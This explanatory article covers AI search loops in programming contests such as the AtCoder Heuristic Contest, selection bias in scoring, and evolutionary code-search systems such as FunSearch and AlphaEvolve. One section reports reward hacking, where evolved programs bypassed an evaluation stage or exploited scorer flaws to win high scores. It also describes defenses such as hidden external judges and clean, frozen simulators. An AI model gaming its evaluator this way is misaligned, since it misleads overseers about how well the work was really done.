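# Search loops and evolutionary agents in AI optimization contests: how they work and what their results show about the model

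## Optimization contests and the propose, test and refine loop

An optimization contest is a programming competition that ranks programs by a numerical score on a problem with no known practical exact solution. Entrants can nearly always improve their score, so they spend the whole contest changing their program, running it, looking at the results and changing it again. In most other programming contests, an entrant is finished once their submission passes its tests.

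Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this work too. Since 2025 AI companies have entered automated agents in contests against human experts, and some of these agents have finished at or near the top. Such an agent combines a language model with ordinary software, called the scaffold, which requests many candidate programs from the model, runs each one on test inputs, stores the scores and then requests improvements to the best. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use much the same method on problems in mathematics and engineering. A high placing therefore depends on the model, the search, the scoring code and the people who set them up, and it takes further experiments to find out how much each contributed.

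### The AtCoder Heuristic Contest

Much of the public evidence comes from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC), which the Japanese company AtCoder has run since 2021. Each contest poses one new problem and lasts either about four hours or one to two weeks. The problems cover routing, planning, puzzles, statistical inference and the control of several agents at once. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) report in *ALE-Bench* that a contest typically draws around 1,000 participants. Three of the researchers work for AtCoder, and most of the others work for Sakana AI, a Japanese company that builds contest agents.

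Entrants submit source code, which AtCoder's servers run on inputs the entrant has not seen, typically with a limit of 2 to 10 seconds per input. A scoring program then scores each output. During the contest, a submission immediately gets a score on 50 to 300 hidden inputs. Entrants also receive an input generator and a visualizer that draws what their program did, so they can test on their own machines as often as they like. A good score there does not guarantee a good score on the hidden inputs. In a short contest, the scores from during the contest decide the final ranking. After a long contest, AtCoder decides the ranking by running the programs again on a larger hidden set.

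One example is the sixth contest, ahc006, a four-hour event in November 2021. A courier works in a square 800 units on a side, with the office in the middle. Each input contains 1,000 delivery orders, each with a restaurant and a customer. The program must pick exactly 50 orders and output a route that starts and ends at the office and visits each chosen restaurant before its customer. The courier can carry any number of meals at once. Distance is horizontal plus vertical, as on a street grid. If the route has length L, the program scores 10⁸/(1000 + L) points for that input, rounded, and AtCoder adds up the points over 100 inputs. Shortening a route from 6,000 to 5,000 raises its score from 14,286 to 16,667. If the program crashes or exceeds the two-second limit on any input, its total score is zero.

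A program cannot try every route in the time allowed. Even at a billion routes a second, it would check only two billion within the two-second limit. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of possibilities at roughly 10²⁰⁰. A direct count gives a higher figure, about 10²²⁸, because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 orders from 1,000 and, for each choice, about 10¹⁴³ sequences of the 100 stops in which every restaurant precedes its customer.

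The ahc006 problem is hard because it is related to the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of places. The number of possible routes is not enough to make it hard, since a road map also has astronomically many routes between two points and computers find the shortest one almost instantly. But the travelling salesperson problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case exactly, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the input, would also give fast methods for a vast class of other problems whose answers are easy to check, and nobody has found one. NP-hardness describes the worst case as inputs grow, so specialized software can still solve some large cases exactly given enough time. A contest program has only two seconds, so it looks for a good route rather than the shortest one.

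### Greedy construction, annealing and beam search

Programmers have a stock of general methods for finding good routes, schedules or packings quickly, and three of them turn up constantly in AHC.

Greedy construction builds a solution one piece at a time, taking whatever looks best at each step. For ahc006, a greedy program could start with an empty route and keep adding the order that lengthens it least, until it has 50 orders. This takes a small fraction of the two-second time limit. But the program never revisits a choice, so an order that added little length at the start may force a long detour at the end.

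Simulated annealing starts with a complete route, perhaps the greedy one, and makes small changes one at a time. A change might swap a chosen order for an unchosen one or move a single stop elsewhere in the sequence. If the change makes the route shorter or leaves its length the same, the program keeps it. If the change makes the route longer by Δ, the program keeps it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature, a number that starts high and falls towards zero during the run.

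Suppose the current route has length 6,000 and an exchange of orders lengthens it to 6,030, so that Δ = 30. Early in the run, with T = 50, the probability of keeping the longer route is exp(−30/50) = exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.41, which is below 0.55, it moves to the longer route, and the score for this input drops for the moment from 14,286 to 14,225. Later, with T = 10, the probability of accepting the same exchange is exp(−3), or about 0.05, so the program would reject it on the same draw. At T = 2 the probability is about three in ten million.

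Annealing sometimes accepts a longer route because a program that took only improvements can get permanently stuck on a route that no single small change shortens, even when a very different route would be much shorter. It accepts longer routes often at first and rarely later. How well it works depends on which changes the programmer allows, how fast the code computes Δ and how quickly T falls. Such details account for much of the difference between a middling entry and a winning one.

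Beam search, like greedy construction, builds a solution step by step, but it carries many unfinished solutions forward. With a beam width of 100, the program would hold 100 partial routes, extend each in several ways, rank all the results and keep the best 100 for the next round. A beam width of one is the same as the greedy method. The programmer has to decide how to rank unfinished routes, which is often the hard part, because a partial route may be short only because it hasn't yet reached any of the awkward stops.

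### Two searches, one inside the other

When an AI agent enters a contest, there are two searches that are easy to confuse. The agent searches for a good program, and the program it submits searches for a good route each time it receives an input.

| | Search inside the program | Search over programs |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the route for one input | the source code |
| A typical step | exchange one order for another | have the model write a new version |
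| What guides it | the length of the route | the total score on test inputs |
| Time per step | around a microsecond | seconds to minutes |
| Time in all | two seconds, in ahc006 | hours or days |

The two levels are even easier to confuse because they use similar methods. Sakana AI's agent, ALE-Agent, uses a method related to beam search to decide which programs to develop further, while the programs themselves often use simulated annealing. Annealing dates from the 1980s, and many human entrants use it too. A strong result on a problem like ahc006 is therefore partly due to a textbook method running millions of times inside the program, and the agent's own contribution is choosing that method and implementing it well.

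The search over programs, in its general form, fits in seven lines:

```
archive = []
while budget remains:
    parent = select(archive)
    program = model(problem, hints, parent and its feedback)
    score, feedback = evaluate(program)
    add program, score and feedback to archive
submit the best program in archive
```

On the first pass, the archive is empty and the model works from the problem statement alone. The hints, or prompt knowledge, are whatever people wrote into the request beforehand, such as advice on how to design an annealing step. The evaluator compiles the program, runs it on test inputs and returns a score with any error messages. The archive holds earlier programs and their scores, and the selection rule determines which of them the model is given next. The loop ends when it reaches its budget, which is set in hours, money, model calls or evaluator runs.

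Imajuku and colleagues ran about the simplest version of this loop. On each pass, their software gave the model the problem, the model's own summary of its earlier attempts, and the best and latest programs with their scores on 50 inputs. After four hours, it submitted the program with the best total score. In that time, OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, wrote more than 100 programs for a problem, which cost about $7. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest.

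When a system of this kind places first, its builders may not know which part was responsible. After ALE-Agent won a four-hour contest in December 2025, Sakana AI wrote that future research would need to identify which elements of the design had contributed most. The main contributor could have been the two commercial models that wrote the code, the hints about annealing, the rule for choosing parents, or the thousands of model calls.

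AtCoder has had to take a position on this because it wants its contests to measure people. Its first AI rules, in *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, responded to the worry that computing resources would decide the outcome if entrants could generate programs in bulk and select the best. Those rules forbade only the automated loop and still let entrants consult a chatbot. That distinction became hard to maintain. By the summer of 2026, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), some ordinary chat services would repeatedly improve and test a program on their own, given only a standard prompt. From 29 August 2026, AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) prohibits generative AI in short contests, apart from translation and some code completion. One stated reason is that more expensive subscriptions may provide better models,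 longer reasoning and more trials, though AtCoder gives no measurements to support this concern. The change in chat services also makes it harder to assign credit, because a loop that was once part of the scaffold now comes with the product, and a result reported for the model may already include some search.

### Performance, rating and ALE-Bench

Raw scores mean little outside their own contest, so AtCoder converts each entrant's rank into a number called performance, using a method similar to the Elo system in chess. Most values lie between 0 and 3,500, and humans who compete regularly average about 1,260. Performance makes results from a routing contest comparable with those from a packing contest, but it doesn't measure the margin of victory or how close the winner came to the best possible solution.

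*ALE-Bench* turns past contests into a standing test for AI systems. It contains 40 AHC problems, 23 from short contests and 17 from long ones, and has a lite version of 10 that an AHC administrator picked for difficulty and variety. The AI system reads the problem, tries out any number of programs within the time limit and submits one. The benchmark scores that program on hidden inputs, finds the rank it would have had among the original human entrants and converts that rank to a performance value. Programs run on the same type of processor as AtCoder's, since a faster one would give the AI an unfair advantage by allowing more annealing steps in two seconds. The AI has a small handicap because it cannot see the live leaderboard, which human entrants sometimes use to guess the leaders' approach.

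On ahc006, o4-mini in the plain loop reached a performance of 2,472, far above the human average. Its results on the other problems ranged from 791 to 2,545. All six of its results above 2,000 came from short contests that suit simulated annealing. Because its results vary so much, an overall score depends heavily on how one combines them, and AtCoder's overall rating gives more weight to the best results.

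AtCoder (2023) described the rating as designed never to fall and to value the best performance over the average. People choose which contests to enter and whether to submit, and a rating that fell after bad results would encourage them to stay away or avoid risks. *AHC rating calculation*, by the programmer siman-man (2023), gives unofficial code for the formula then in force. Each performance p enters a list 100 times, as p − 724 ln(j) for j from 1 to 100, so a result of 2,500 appears as 2,500, 1,998, 1,704 and so on. The code sorts the entries from all contests together and takes a weighted average of the top 100, in which each entry counts about 17% less than the one above it.

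Two entrants with the same average performance of 1,500 over ten contests can get very different ratings. If one scores exactly 1,500 every time, the formula gives a rating of about 1,420. If the other scores 2,500 twice and 1,250 eight times, the rating is about 1,900, because copies of the two high results fill the top ten places in the list and the eight lower results have little effect.

The revision described in AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System* took effect in 2025. It gives older results less weight and counts a short contest half as much as a long one. Even so, Imajuku and colleagues find that a single exceptional performance can inflate an AI's rating, and they use o4-mini as their example. Its rating of 2,104 puts it in the top 11.8% of active AtCoder users, but its average performance of 1,520 puts it only in the top 22.3%. Humans rated between 2,050 and 2,150 reached a performance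 of 1,600 in 56.2% of their contests. The model did so in 32.5%, which is close to the figure for people rated 1,600 to 1,700. It reached 2,400 slightly more often than humans in its rating range, in 5.0% of contests against 4.0%, but that amounts to only two of its 40 problems. Its rating probably also benefits from the number of entries, because those humans had entered only 27 contests on average and extra tries help under a formula that favours peaks.

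For these reasons, Imajuku and colleagues recommend judging AI systems by average performance and by how much results vary across problems. Their own averages come from one run per configuration, and each run lasted at most four hours, even on problems that human entrants had worked on for up to two weeks.

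## What the evaluator gives the loop, and how it misleads

A search loop keeps whatever scores highest, so any fault in the scoring carries over into its final submission. AHC entrants can evaluate their programs with an input generator, a local scorer, a visualizer and the scores of their submissions.

### What an entrant can learn during a contest

An entrant can use the generator and the local scorer to estimate how good a program is, and more computing time makes the estimate more precise. The visualizer helps explain the score. In ahc006, the courier problem, a drawing might show one long trip to a far corner for a single restaurant, which the entrant couldn't tell from a total of 1.5 million points. Submitting the program confirms that it compiles and finishes in time on AtCoder's servers, and gives a score to compare with the leaderboard.

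Contest rules can limit how often entrants submit, but not how often they test programs locally. The rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* don't penalize resubmitting but require at least five minutes between submissions, which allows 12 an hour. At two seconds per input, testing an ahc006 program locally on 50 inputs takes 100 seconds of processor time. A machine with 50 free cores could finish that test in two seconds and score about 1,800 programs an hour, and the entrant would submit only the best of them.

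Human entrants have the same scorer and can run it just as often. A person can write a script that tries a thousand starting temperatures for simulated annealing overnight, but can't write a thousand different programs. The machine's advantage is therefore the speed at which it writes programs to score. It produces new source code within seconds or minutes, works on many versions at once and starts the next as soon as a score arrives. A person with only a dozen versions to test in a four-hour contest leaves most of the scorer's capacity unused, except when tuning parameters.

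People may get more out of the visualizer's pictures. The benchmark lets AI systems use the visualizer too, but in their main experiments Imajuku and colleagues gave the models only text from the test runs. A model that gets a list of scores has to work out that the route contains a detour, perhaps by adding code that prints the length of each leg.

### How picking the best inflates its score

A score on 50 inputs is an estimate, because a program does better on some inputs than on others. Suppose a program's score varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 20% of its average. Averaging over n random inputs divides that by √n, so the average over 50 has a standard error of 20%/√50, or 2.8%. This is tolerable for a single program. The estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and it is within 2.8% of the true value about two times in three.

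Suppose the loop writes 1,000 equally good programs, tests each on its own 50 random inputs and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of the 1,000 errors will be, on average, 3.24 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 2.8%, the winner will appear about 9% better than the rest, even though all the programs are equally good.

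This is selection bias, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates, so even a short search produces much of it. The best of 10 equally good programs looks 4.4% better than it is, the best of 100 looks 7.1% better, and the best of 10,000 looks 10.9% better.

In a real search the programs differ in quality, so noise also leads to worse choices. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 2.8%, the same as the measurement error, the winner of 1,000 will look about 13% better than the average program, but only half of that, 6.5%, will be real. With a noiseless evaluator, the winner would be 9.2% better than average.

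### Shared inputs, fresh inputs and staged re-testing

The easiest fix is to test every program on the same 50 inputs. Much of the variation in scores is common to all programs, since an ahc006 input whose restaurants and customers lie close together gives every program a high score. On shared inputs, this common part moves all the scores together and doesn't affect which program wins. If it makes up 90% of the variance, the error in comparing programs falls to 2.8% × √0.1, or 0.9%. The best of 1,000 equally good programs then looks only 2.9% better than it is. When the programs differ in quality, as in the previous example, the winner's true advantage rises from 6.5% to 8.7%. The 90% is an assumption, and the share will be lower when the programs use very different methods.

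If the loop uses the same inputs throughout the search, the code can end up fitting their peculiarities, because each new version builds on programs that did well on those inputs. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *Barbarians at the Gate*, where they used a search loop to write scheduling programs for cheap cloud machines that are not always available. When the search tested candidates against a single pattern of availability, the resulting program did worse on other patterns. They recommend broader and more varied tests.

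Testing the winner on fresh inputs removes the bias from its reported score, because those inputs had no part in choosing it. If the loop has picked a mediocre program, the fresh test will show that it is mediocre but won't replace it with a better one. In its finals, AtCoder uses new inputs for the final tests and runs only each entrant's last submission that compiled, so a lucky provisional score doesn't carry over. In short contests, where the provisional score stands, an entrant can try several versions and finish with whichever scored best, even if it did so by luck.

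An AHC entrant needs only processor time to do more testing, and a loop can concentrate that time on the programs that might win, a method called an evaluation cascade. Suppose the loop tests 1,000 equally good programs on 50 inputs each, again with independent errors, and then re-tests the top 20 on 500 fresh inputs each. The standard error in the second stage is 20%/√500, or 0.9%. The largest of 20 errors is on average 1.87 standard errors, so the winner looks 1.7% better than it is. The two stages take 60,000 program runs. Testing all 1,000 programs on 500 inputs would take 500,000 runs and leave a larger bias, 2.9%, because the winner would be the luckiest of 1,000 programs rather than of 20. However, a good program may miss the top 20 because of bad luck in the first stage.

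### A search for ways to answer mathematics questions

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) show how much selection bias can matter. In one experiment, they used search methods to design scaffolds for answering questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each scaffold was a procedure that could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question, for example to draft an answer and then check it.

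They compared three search methods. ADAS and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve both build on earlier candidates; ADAS evaluated up to 90 scaffolds and ShinkaEvolve about 60. The third, a simple baseline, requested scaffolds independently until it had evaluated 50, then kept the best. All three guided their search with validation scores from the 2024 competition, which has 30 questions. Each scaffold answered every question three times, giving 90 answers. Validation sets of about 100 questions, counting repeats, are typical in this kind of work because evaluating one scaffold usually costs between $1 and $10.

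The researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 competition. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every search method. The 2025 questions are probably harder, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the researchers' hand-designed scaffolds lost only about 5 points. Those scaffolds asked the model the same question 5 or 10 times and took the most common answer. On the test questions, this majority vote did better than everything the searches had found.

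They also reran the chosen scaffolds on the 2024 questions, this time with ten answers per question, and the accuracies were lower than the searches had reported. This is better evidence of selection bias, because the questions were no harder than before. The simple baseline had looked like the best of the three methods, but with more repeats there was no clear difference between it and ShinkaEvolve.

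All the scaffolds already faced the same questions, so sharing inputs would not have helped. The noise comes from the model, which can answer the same question differently each time. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 answers per question. By the square-root rule, three answers per question leave it at about 2.2 points, so the best-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is. The extra drop for the searched scaffolds was roughly that size. The match may be partly luck, because the noise estimate comes from a majority-vote scaffold on the 2025 questions and the 50 candidates were not equally good.

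To fix this, they used a cascade that re-tests the most promising scaffolds with more repeats. They estimate that re-testing the top 20% costs half as much as giving every candidate the larger test. They also stopped choosing by average accuracy, which can favour an erratic scaffold. A scaffold that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% the tenth time averages 20.8%, which is higher than the average of one that always scores 20%, even though the erratic scaffold loses nine times in ten. Instead, they chose the scaffold most likely to beat all the others if each were run once. With both changes, the simple baseline found a scaffold better than any from the earlier searches, but only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

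Contest programs are easier to measure. When the same researchers ran search methods on *ALE-Bench* problems, they found the variance low enough that they didn't need a cascade.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

Re-testing helps identify scores that were due to luck, and using fresh inputs also helps identify programs that fit the old inputs too closely. Neither helps if the scoring code has a flaw, because a program that exploits the flaw will score well on every input. Suppose the ahc006 scorer didn't check that the courier visits each restaurant before its customer. A program could then ignore that order and produce shorter routes in every test.

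Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. In thousands of attempts, one program may by chance trigger a bug that raises its score, and the loop will keep that program and give it to the model as an example to improve on.

Cheng and colleagues evolved code to detect failures in a system of several AI agents. Some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the full task. The researchers advise combining several measures, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding adversarial tests designed to make cheating programs fail.

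A score can also reward the wrong thing when the code has no bug. In another of their problems, the program rearranges a table before a language model processes it row by row. If consecutive rows begin with the same text, the model can reuse earlier computation. The score was half the proportion of text reused plus half of 1/(1 + runtime). If the runtime falls from 3 to 1, the second part rises from 0.125 to 0.25, so a program could lose 25 percentage points of reuse and still get the same score. The search in fact kept reuse at about the same level and cut the runtime to a third, but the formula had still fixed in advance how much reuse could be traded for speed. Cheng and colleagues say they struggled to set such weights on a different problem, balancing work between processors.

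A flawed evaluator also spoils comparisons between search systems, because some may have exploited the flaw more than others. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports results for an agent system on 24 problems, including seven from AHC. The original evaluator for one of the others, a signal processing problem, allowed reward hacking. The researchers excluded that evaluator's scores from their comparisons, corrected the evaluator and reran all the competing systems.

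Another fix is to put the evaluator out of the agent's reach. In the benchmark *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), agents speed up 722 kernels (short pieces of performance-critical code). An external judge runs each submission on hidden, randomly varied inputs, checks the output and measures the time. The researchers also moved the optimized code to another machine. Between 93% and 99% of the answers without device-specific code remained correct, and the kernels with the largest speedups on the first machine mostly had the largest on the second. Similarly, an agent in AHC would gain nothing by tampering with the scorer on its own machine, because the official score comes from AtCoder's servers.

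### Cheap substitutes for slow evaluators

Contest programs take seconds to test, but in some engineering problems a single evaluation takes more than a day. A loop can't try thousands of candidates at that rate, so it needs a proxy evaluator, a faster test whose results roughly agree with the real test's.

*Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better prefetchers, the parts of a processor that predict which data a program will need and fetch it from memory early. The official evaluation simulates each design on 610 recorded workloads for a single core and 483 combinations of workloads for four cores. It takes more than 25 hours and about 3,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour).

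The DuoArchitect system builds on DuoDiscover, an October 2026 framework for searches that combine evaluators needing little compute with ones needing a lot. AI agents write the prefetchers and customize their own quick tests, called yardsticks. In the main run, which lasted about 13 days, agents screened an estimated 19,800 designs with yardsticks. They sent 1,521 of these to an intermediate test with 131 workloads and 14 or 15 combinations, which took two to four hours per design. Only 22 designs went through the official evaluation. Running it on all 19,800 would have taken about 59 million core-hours, while the researchers put the total for all their runs at a little over 300,000.

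A faster test is useful only if it ranks designs in roughly the same order as the slower one. Kon and colleagues checked for this agreement on pairs of designs whose scores differed by at least 0.1%.

| Workloads in the yardstick | Speed compared with the intermediate test | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 times as fast | 86% (19 of 22) |
| 16 to 20 | 26 times | 77% (55 of 71) |
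| 7 to 15 | 65 times | 57% (142 of 250) |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times | 50% (67 of 135) |

Guessing at random would get 50% right, so the smallest yardsticks were useless for ranking. They were also no faster than the next size up, because compiling and starting the simulator took most of the time. The first row has only 22 pairs, so the difference between it and the second could easily be chance. If so, the yardsticks with 16 to 20 workloads gave good accuracy for the time they took.

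The smaller evaluations used fewer workloads and also simulated a shorter stretch of each, so the table doesn't show which reduction did the harm. An earlier check on eight published designs suggests it was using fewer workloads. That changed which design came first, whereas simulating a shorter stretch of every workload kept 26 of the 28 pairs of designs in the same order as the full-length simulation. This fits the arithmetic of selection bias, because running many inputs briefly is better than running a few at length when the inputs differ greatly.

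Some proxies leave out part of the problem. Four cores share one cache, and a prefetcher that speeds up one core may slow down the others. A single-core test can't detect this, and short four-core runs predicted longer ones poorly because competition for the shared cache takes time to build up. The intermediate test therefore always included four-core combinations.

*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes a system that gives a language-model agent more freedom, letting it write new objective functions to guide the search while the schedule of experiments stays fixed. New objectives might help when the real goal gives too little guidance early on. But they can also reward something nobody wanted, a risk that yardsticks mostly avoid because they estimate a score people have already chosen. A measure becomes a worse guide once people or programs start optimizing for it,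 a general problem known as Goodhart's law.

The prefetcher agents used their quick tests for diagnosis as well as ranking. Each agent had a private copy of the simulator that it could modify. One agent made one kind of memory lookup take no time, and some workloads ran 7% to 19% faster, which showed that the lookup was a bottleneck. Further tests showed at which cache level a remedy would work, and the resulting mechanism improved the score on the intermediate test by 1.24%. Human contestants get this sort of diagnostic information from a visualizer.

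In a scored run, the same modification would be cheating. The system therefore takes a frozen copy of each submitted design and compiles it against a clean simulator, in a container without network access. It rejects designs that read the simulator's private data, exceed the storage limits or exactly match one of the eight published designs. It also keeps the official scores out of the agents' prompts and notes. *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) argues more generally that research agents need frequent, detailed feedback to search efficiently, but that the final validation needs protection from repeated use. If the agents could revise their designs in response to the official scores, the official workloads would become more search inputs, and selection bias would return.

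The system also tested the final design on combinations it had not used in the search, which shows how far the search scores overstated the result. On a simulated processor with reduced caches, the design improved four-core performance by 14.0% on the 14 combinations used in the search and by 12.0% on 469 others. Most of the gain therefore carried over, and some of the difference may arise because 14 combinations are too few to represent the whole set.

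## Evolving a population of programs: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

A search loop that always builds on its best program can get stuck, as simulated annealing would if it accepted only improvements. Small edits may no longer improve that program, even though a weaker one contains an idea that would lead to a better result. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve therefore keep a population of programs in the archive and sometimes build on one that isn't the best.

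The practice of evolving programs is decades older than language models. In genetic programming, software makes random changes to a pool of programs, scores the results and keeps the better ones. Researchers borrow terms from biology and say that a mutation turns a parent program into a child, and that each round of children is a generation. Few random changes to source code do anything useful, so people had to design a suitable set of mutations for each problem. In FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a language model writes the changes.

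### FunSearch: one function inside a fixed program

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, evolves a single function inside a human-written program called the skeleton. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to online bin packing, among other problems. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin before it sees the next, using as few bins as possible. The skeleton puts each item in the bin with the highest priority, and the model writes only the function that computes the priorities.

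The search began from a standard rule called best fit, which puts each item in the bin where it would leave the least space. An invented example shows how the loop can improve on this rule. Each bin holds 10 units, and an empty bin is always available. Input A has items of size 6, 3, 4 and 7, and input B has items of size 5, 2 and 3. On input A, best fit puts the 3 in with the 6. No later item fits in the remaining space of 1, and the 4 and the 7 each need a new bin.

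FunSearch requests four programs per prompt. Suppose one crashes and FunSearch discards it. The table shows the other three and a program from the next generation. In the formulas, *left* is the space a bin would have left after taking the item.

| Generation | Priority of a bin | Bins for A | Bins for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −left (best fit) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1/(left + 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
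| 1 | left | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 if left = 0, otherwise left | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | −left if left = 0 or left ≥ 3, otherwise −10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The function 1/(left + 1) ranks bins in the same order as best fit, so it changes nothing. The last program of generation 1 fills a bin exactly if it can and otherwise opens a new one. This rule is the best so far on A but wastes bins on B, so a loop that kept only the program with the best total would discard it.

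FunSearch keeps it. It groups together the programs that get identical scores on every input, and to build a prompt it first picks a group and then a program within the group. The probability of picking group i, with average score s_i, is

P_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T), where T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N)/N).

FunSearch divides its population into ten separate parts, called islands, and n is the number of programs on the island that supplies the prompt. The temperature T works much as it does in annealing. It starts at T₀, falls towards zero as the island grows by N programs, and then jumps back to T₀. The paper's supplement gives T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000.

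If the score is minus the average number of bins, best fit scores −2 and the exact-fit rule scores −2.5. At T = 0.1, FunSearch picks best fit's group 99.3% of the time and the exact-fit rule 0.7% of the time. Each prompt contains two earlier programs. If FunSearch draws them independently, about one prompt in 75 contains one from each group. A run of a million programs uses about 250,000 prompts, so at that rate about 3,300 of them would contain such a pair.

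When FunSearch draws this pair, it sorts the two programs by score. It labels the exact-fit rule version 0 and best fit version 1, then adds the first line of an empty version 2 for the model to complete. The prompt doesn't include the scores, so the model can tell which program did better only from the numbering. In the example, the model combines the two into a rule that takes an exact fit if there is one, avoids leaving a gap of 1 or 2, and otherwise uses best fit. The new rule needs three bins in total, the fewest possible. Several of the rules that FunSearch actually discovered follow a similar strategy, using the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight.

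Within a group, FunSearch prefers shorter programs, although the formula as printed has a sign error and would favour longer ones. If the intended weight is exp(−(length − shortest)/longest), the preference is mild. In a group whose longest program has 400 characters, that program gets 61% of the weight of one with 200.

Each of the ten islands starts with a copy of the same initial program. FunSearch takes the examples for each prompt from one island and adds the resulting programs to that island. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island, so that a stuck search can restart from a more promising program.

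The islands matter most when scores are whole numbers. At T = 0.1, FunSearch is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely to pick a group that scores one point higher than another. So it almost always builds on an island's best group, and most of the variety has to come from differences between islands.

FunSearch used Codey, a fast code-writing model from Google, without extra training on the problems. The results took on the order of a million generated programs. One problem took two million, and the paper's supplement estimates that this run would cost $800 to $1,400 with a comparable open model, using 15 GPUs for the model and five servers for the evaluator over two days.

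In bin packing, the researchers measured how many more bins a rule used than a theoretical minimum. On a standard set of small test cases, FunSearch's rule used 5.30% more and best fit used 5.81% more. The gap widened on larger cases, although FunSearch had evolved the rule using only small ones. Another rule, which FunSearch evolved on inputs with 5,000 items, exceeded the minimum by 0.03% on inputs with 100,000 items, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

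The best-known result concerns cap sets, a problem in pure mathematics. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. FunSearch evolved a priority function that decided which list to add next. For n = 8 it found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found one of that size, so one or two runs would probably have missed it.

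### AlphaEvolve: edits to whole files

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, removes most of these restrictions. FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of Python, while AlphaEvolve evolves up to hundreds of lines in any programming language (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). Users put special comments around the parts of a file that may change, and the rest stays fixed. In the bin-packing example, they could mark the loop that handles the items as well as the priority function. The model might then rewrite the loop to keep track of the sizes of the items that have arrived so far.

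Each cycle starts with a parent program and several others from the archive. The prompt contains their code, their scores and the output of their test runs, along with any background the user supplies, such as equations or research papers. A language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate archive.

The model usually replies with a list of edits, known as a diff, which saves it from rewriting the whole file. Each edit gives an exact piece of the existing code and the code to put in its place. The last step of the bin-packing example would look roughly like this:

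```
find:          return -left
replace with:  return -left if left == 0 or left >= 3 else -10
```

AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores the results. Its two models are Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produces many suggestions quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and more capable and occasionally contributes a better one. An evaluation cascade tests new programs on small, easy cases first. Since the loop needs only thousands of programs, it can use on the order of 100 hours of computing to test each one. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

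The evaluator can return several scores. In the example, the numbers of bins for A and B could be separate scores, and the exact-fit rule would then lead on A despite its poor total. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores often improved results even on the one they cared about. They suggest this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, which gives the model a wider range of examples.

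The archive has to keep such programs available. Novikov and colleagues say only that their method is inspired by islands and by MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts programs into cells by their traits and keeps the best in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits. If one trait is length, a short program with a mediocre score survives as long as no other short program scores higher.

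The AlphaEvolve paper doesn't disclose which traits the archive uses, how many islands it has, how the loop chooses parents or what share of the calls goes to each model. It also doesn't give exact numbers of candidates. One program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices came from 15 successive mutations, but that count includes only the changes that led to the final version. The loop may have tried hundreds of others for each of them.

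Other developers have written similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). These developers had to make some design choices themselves, so their results are only indirect evidence about AlphaEvolve. Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, users can set each model's share of the calls. By default, the prompt includes only the code that AlphaEvolve may change, but the documentation recommends including the surrounding code for complex problems.

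One of AlphaEvolve's practical results was also a packing problem. Google's data centres must assign each arriving job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle wastes the idle half. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this priority:

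−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. A machine with c = m = 0.5 gets −3, while one with c = 0.9 and m = 0.1 gets about −10.1. The rule therefore gives higher scores to machines that have plenty of room and whose free processors and memory are in the proportion the job needs. The researchers tested it on workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across Google's data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. This is strong evidence, because the gain held up in actual use.

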